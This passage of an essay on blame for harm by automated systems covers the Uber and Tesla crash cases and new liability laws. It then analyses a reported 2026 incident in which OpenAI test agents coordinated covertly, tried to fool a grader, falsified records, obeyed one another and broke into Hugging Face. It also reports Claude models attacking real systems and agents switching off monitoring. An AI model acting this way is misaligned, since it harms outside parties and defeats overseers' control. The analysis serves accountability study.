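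The crash was also foreseeable. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, called the sequence of events "predictable except for the exact time and place", and the elevator company could foresee its strandings in the same way. The case therefore looks more like a misallocation of blame than a gap. If List is right, we have no reason to expect all these people's shares of blame to add up to what the chauffeur would deserve, so a shortfall would not be evidence of a gap.

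### Negligence, defects and strict liability

Because Uber settled with Herzberg's family, no court decided what the company owed them. The family could have sued on several legal grounds, some of which depend much more on fault than others.

To win a claim for negligence, Herzberg's family would have had to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her death. They had good evidence against both Vasquez and Uber. An employer must normally also pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, even if it supervised them properly.

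Suppose a jury had valued the family's loss at $10 million and assigned 20 per cent of the fault to Herzberg, 40 per cent to Vasquez and 40 per cent to Uber. Arizona law reduces damages by the victim's own share of the fault, so the family would have received $8 million. Uber would have owed all of it, including the $4 million for Vasquez's share of the fault, so even a rule based on fault can make one party pay for another's.

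Under product liability law in most US states, someone harmed by a defective product can win by showing that it was unreasonably dangerous when the maker sold it, without showing that the maker was careless. Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. That looks like a defect, and Uber could have designed the software better. In the company's own simulation, a version of the software from six months later braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her.

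But this kind of liability normally applies to products a company has put on the market, and Uber was testing a prototype it had not sold. Volvo had sold the car, but with an emergency braking system that Uber later disabled with Volvo's help. This rule, designed to protect the public from dangerous products, might therefore have been harder to apply to an experimental car than to a finished one.

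Strict liability can also attach to an activity, whether or not any product is defective, as courts have long held for blasting with explosives. If Arizona had treated the testing of self-driving cars the same way, the family would have needed to show little more than that the test car killed Herzberg. They would probably have got their money sooner, but nobody would have had to establish whether Uber had done anything wrong. The family received a settlement and the NTSB explained the crash, but neither the settlement nor the investigation established who was to blame.

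### The Tesla verdict

In Benavides v. Tesla, a jury divided responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

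In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It made Tesla liable for $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). These sums are Tesla's share of about $129 million in total losses. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victims.

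Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers that Autopilot did not replace their attention, but its advertising had also given the opposite impression. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 Tesla video, later revealed to have been staged, which told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". That comes close to describing a moral crumple zone. A company that advertises a car this way should expect some drivers to stop watching the road.

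In a brief supporting Tesla, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise and limited government, objects to the punitive damages. It points out that the case was about strict liability, which requires no fault, whereas Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. It argues that Tesla was guilty of neither, because the company followed industry standards and tried to reduce misuse, and the driver was mainly at fault.

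The distinction is sound, but it does not show that Tesla was blameless. A company can sell a defective product knowing how dangerous it is, and the brief concedes that Florida courts have sometimes allowed punitive damages in strict liability cases. If the jury did not have to find that Tesla was careless, the 33 per cent figure may reflect how much a defect contributed to the crash more than how badly the company behaved.

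The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla has appealed. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeal court to overturn the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief against the verdict, lists the appeal as pending.

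### New laws in California and Europe

Uber and Tesla could each blame a distracted driver, so neither needed to argue that a machine had acted on its own. Makers of more autonomous systems may have no driver to blame. California's AB 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm.

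AB 316 does not impose strict liability. A victim still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for her claim, and defendants can still bring evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen and other people's fault. In a case like Tempe, Uber could not argue that nobody was responsible because the software had made its own decision, but it could still shift the blame onto Vasquez, the nearest human. California's suit against OpenAI over a break-in by the company's agents may show how much difference the law makes.

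The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853 of 23 October 2024, replaces a directive from 1985 and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused her harm, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

Several provisions suit machines that learn. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. They must also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A manufacturer is still fully liable to the victim when someone else's conduct contributed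 to the harm, though it may be able to recover some of the money from that person. In a European case like Benavides, the maker of a defective car could owe the victims all of their compensation, even if the driver was mostly to blame.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help victims prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. The EU kept the measure that compensates victims without proof of fault, but claims based on fault still depend mainly on national law.

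### Suing a machine that has no owner

All these rules work only if there is a person or company to sue. For an AI agent that has outlived its owner, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes that the law could treat the agent itself as a person for limited purposes, such as making contracts and paying for damage. The law could do this without deciding whether the agent is conscious, and without giving it a vote or any other human right.

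The model for suing an AI agent is maritime law. Ships can do great damage while their owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts allow people to sue the ship itself. If the owner does not appear, the court can have the ship sold to pay the claim. A court could likewise seize an AI agent's money or order that its software stop running. The agent would need a stable identity, for instance through an official register, so that victims and courts could find it.

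Legal personhood in this sense is a way to compensate victims. It does not make the agent a moral agent, just as suing a ship does not imply that the ship has wronged anyone.

The main objection is that companies could use such legal persons to avoid liability, as Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 in *Of, for, and by the People*. If a company sets up an agent as a separate legal person with $50,000 in its account, and the agent causes $5 million of damage, victims who can claim only from the agent will recover 1% of their losses. The company may already have taken the profits, and it can start another copy of the software the next day. A shipowner has more to lose, because a ship is valuable and nobody can copy it.

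The proposal is most convincing when there is no owner to find, but a rule limited to such cases would reward people for hiding their ownership. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring every registered agent to carry insurance and letting victims sue any human owner or developer they later identify. Neither measure would help with an agent that nobody had registered. In Tempe, everyone knew who had built and operated the driving system, and making the car a legal person would have given Uber another party to blame.

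## The 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents

The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's computers in July 2026 often recognised that they had no permission to be there, wrote this down and carried on. The view that today's AI systems are merely minimal agents is therefore harder to apply to them than to Uber's driving system, which never recognised that Elaine Herzberg was crossing the road.

The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where people share AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's own account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI could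 redact private information from their report.

### From a test to a break-in

Each agent was a separate run of a language model that could operate a computer. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, and the rest on its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could hack. It told each one to break into a practice program through a specific weakness and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

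Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed together. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages in a software library the agents shared, and asked for help there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

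Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce any flag without doing the task. They still expected to fail, because they had read a paper about the test and inferred that a grader would check how they got the flag. Hundreds began to study how to fool this grader. Some hoped to find clues on Hugging Face, and on 10 July one of them found working login details for the platform online. The next day agents broke into the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part. They attempted some 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that they also gained access to five customer datasets.

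OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader. The agents could have passed on the first night by handing in the flags.

METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping their peers. The main motive seemed to be the grader for about 60 agents and the solutions for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

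### What the agents knew about the rules

OpenAI instructed each agent to use only the specified weakness. METR found that agents often wrote that they were exceeding this limit. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). METR found no agent that had concluded the break-in was part of its task, though it examined only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question.

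An agent can know a rule and still be wrong about who may lift it. The agents gave one another assignments, and some treated these as orders. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped on the grounds that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, which may explain why the agents obeyed one another so readily.

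A new employee who follows a plausible order from a colleague has a partial excuse. The agents' excuse is weaker, because their orders came from other agents over a channel that none of them had permission to use. It would also cover only some of them. Of the 100 agents that METR classified, 25 joined at least partly because of an assignment or a division of labour.

### Whether their written reasons moved them

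One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." When people give bad reasons like this, we hold them answerable for those reasons. But it is uncertain whether the agent continued *because* its peers were doing it.

There is some evidence that the agents wrote candidly. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small fakes that they made as tests. But they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they thought the grader would not read it.

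A candid explanation can still be wrong, like that of the manager who does not realise that an applicant's accent swayed her. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them. Many joined soon after finding the message board. Imitation or a habit from training might explain this as well as their stated reasons do. OpenAI found that an earlier training run had increasingly rewarded agents for searching systems for hidden files and grading code.

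The best check would be to rerun the episode with one detail changed, such as making the tasks solvable, as in the tests with Marta's dilemma. If the agents still attacked just as often, the impossibility of the original task probably did not cause the attacks. METR could not try this because OpenAI had shut down the research model and barred even its own researchers from using it.

The transcripts were also so long that METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious. Other runs of Sol had taken part in the attack, so it was not a fully independent reader.

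### Whether they recognised a wrong

Some agents used moral language and acted on it. One saw that others were taking control of Hugging Face's servers, called this "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another could have deleted or restarted the company's machines and chose not to because of the ethical risk, but it kept using the stolen access.

One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the other agents to consent or veto. One of them vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent dropped it. The vetoing agent went by the name 38148C, as did the agent that had found the login details and the first way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers.

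Perhaps 38148C thought it worse to deceive a person than to break into a computer. Or it may have learned that "social engineering" is the name of something forbidden. Its conduct fits the second explanation better. The email was wrong mainly because the agents were trying to use improper means to get data they had no right to, and this applies at least as strongly to the break-in. An agent that understood this objection to the email should have seen that it also applied to the break-in.

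The agents showed more consideration for one another. To learn about the grader, some recruited volunteers among the other agents for experiments that would ruin the volunteers' own chances of passing. One agent promised to take part, tried to put it off, and then wrote that "continuity and fairness says go". It could apply the idea of fairness to a promise made to its peers, while agents on the same message board were taking people's data without their agreement. Gang members can also be scrupulous with each other, and we take that as a sign that they understand obligations but ignore most of them. The agents' behaviour has another possible explanation, because OpenAI believes that their unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in teamwork.

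None of the agents told a human what was happening. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered doing so. One decided that reporting exposed passwords was not its task.

### Whether they could have held back

Of 533 agents that were already using the message board well before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in, and the rest, at most 53, stayed out. Nearly all the agents were runs of the same model, so the refusals show that this model could refuse in almost the same circumstances in which other runs joined in. We never have such direct evidence about a person, because we cannot put someone through the same day twice. The agents therefore seem to meet Fischer and Ravizza's undemanding standard of reactivity to reasons.

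But language models choose their words partly at random. If a refusal was due to chance, it is weak evidence about whether the agents that joined had any control over what they did. A later result from OpenAI is stronger evidence. The agents in the test ran without the standing instructions and software that surround ChatGPT when customers use it. When OpenAI added these, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell in some cases by a factor of more than 100. So the models could hold back, and whether they did depended heavily on arrangements OpenAI had chosen.

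The agents partly met two of List's conditions of fitness to be held responsible, since they had much of the relevant knowledge and some control. Their moral agency is much more doubtful. A few treated outsiders' interests as a reason to stop, but most of those that raised an ethical worry immediately overrode it, and the vetoed email suggests that even some of the restraint followed learned categories. It still seems right to call them minimal agents. But a thermostat is exempt from responsibility because it cannot represent the people it affects, and that reason does not apply to these agents.

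### Claude's break-ins and the false police tip

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

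These models had an excuse that the OpenAI agents lacked, because someone they had reason to trust had told them that nothing real was at stake. A security consultant is not to blame for attacking a system that her client has told her is only a mock-up. But if she then sees signs that the customers are real and carries on, she is recklessly risking other people's property.

Anthropic could mean "reckless" as a functional criticism, as when an engineer calls a brake unreliable. A moral criticism would require knowing that the models understood why it mattered whether the systems were real. The faulty connection was an ordinary malfunction, and the people who set up the test are the ones to ask about it.

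A smaller incident is harder to classify. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam. The act resembles an excusable mistake if the model took the form for part of an exercise and had no sign that it was real, but recklessness if it ignored such signs. A person who did the same could have diverted detectives from a murder. The police directed their anger at the company, calling its two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

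The agents that broke into Hugging Face knew that the servers were real and belonged to someone else, so they were not mistaken about the facts. If people had done this, we would call it deliberate wrongdoing. As a machine fault, it was not simply a breakdown. It is most like the thermostat that works properly but has the wrong target, because the agents very competently pursued a passing grade when OpenAI wanted an honest measurement.

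### Repair and the language of misconduct

OpenAI shut down and encrypted the research model, paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. It is retraining its models to recognise broken tasks, stop safely and distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. It is also isolating its test systems more strictly. It now requires automatic monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false before they are expected to pause the activity. In October, Anthropic reported that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding further unintended actions on real websites.

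All of these measures are repairs, most clearly the shutdown. It applied equally to the agents that attacked Hugging Face and to those that refused. Punishing the agents that refused would be unjust, but shutting them all down makes sense as a repair, because they were runs of the same model and the fault was in something they all shared.

People nonetheless described the agents in the language of misconduct. METR called one agent's behaviour "malicious and deceptive". It has urged companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produced them, The Decoder reports. METR wants to know the motives so that developers can change them. In Strawson's terms this is the objective attitude, although the vocabulary comes from the participant attitude.

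People seeking accountability for the break-in looked to OpenAI. In August, 15 states criticised the company's "complete lack of oversight", according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama later issued a subpoena.

### What OpenAI knew and when

The break-in followed a long series of events inside OpenAI. The dates below come from OpenAI and METR, except for the company's enquiry on 17 July, which Fortune reported.

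| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet | An internal team noticed both in late May |
| 26 June to 7 July | Took control of the shared software library and overloaded it | Security staff repaired it, which also erased the messages, and OpenAI restarted the tests |
| 8 to 13 July | Built a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |
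| 13 to 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | On 17 July, asked Hugging Face as a customer whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 to 21 July | Gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | Received a security alert, connected the events and announced its involvement |

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the problem in early July did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. That may partly excuse those leaders, but it excuses the company less, because the company had the information in late May, much as the ferry company had its captains' warnings.

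OpenAI also had a reason for relaxing its safeguards, because a company cannot find out how dangerous a model's hacking skills are if the model refuses to hack. But that did not justify leaving the model unmonitored. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not do so in these tests. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The system it had in July would probably have done less well, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight. Even a less sensitive monitor, though, would have had tens of thousands of messages to flag.

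### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations.

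California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also asks for a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted 80 incidents against both, the penalties would total $400,000, about the price of the computing that METR used in its six-day investigation. A court could count the violations differently, but the ordered changes and the loss of profits probably matter more than the penalties.

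Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His complaint about selective enforcement is fair, since Anthropic's models broke into real systems too. But it is a weak defence against the charge that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger, because he says that every major laboratory, which includes OpenAI, has identified it.

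OpenAI did not blame the agents in the statement that Boone quotes. In August it had described the incident as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is true, and California does not need to deny it to make its case. AB 316 would in any case stop OpenAI from using the lack of human direction as a defence.

### Whether a responsibility gap opened

OpenAI was testing agents for their skill at breaking into computers, with reduced safeguards, after some had already escaped. There was an obvious danger that one of them might break into a computer outside the test. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face in search of a grader that did not exist, but it could foresee the danger without knowing those details. The elevator company could likewise foresee its strandings without knowing where they would happen, and OpenAI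 was in a better position than the elevator company. The agents used flaws that nobody had known about, which makes the failure of the barriers more excusable, but companies add monitoring because barriers may fail.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, the company was at least negligent, and the break-in did not leave the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described. Human hackers who knowingly did the same would deserve harsher blame than a company that failed to watch its experiments, but, as in Tempe, that difference does not show that some blame is missing.

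OpenAI says that "an internal team" saw the signs in May, but it has not told outsiders who received the warning or who decided to restart the tests in July. Veluwenkamp would call this an epistemic responsibility gap, and the lawsuit may help close it. METR could not, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

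A better candidate for a real responsibility gap would be a break-in by agents that a company had isolated and monitored as carefully as could reasonably be expected. Such a case may occur. Boone reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. After publishing these findings, OpenAI could hardly claim that a failure of its monitoring was unforeseeable. It would have to show that running the agents was worth the risk to people who had never agreed to it.
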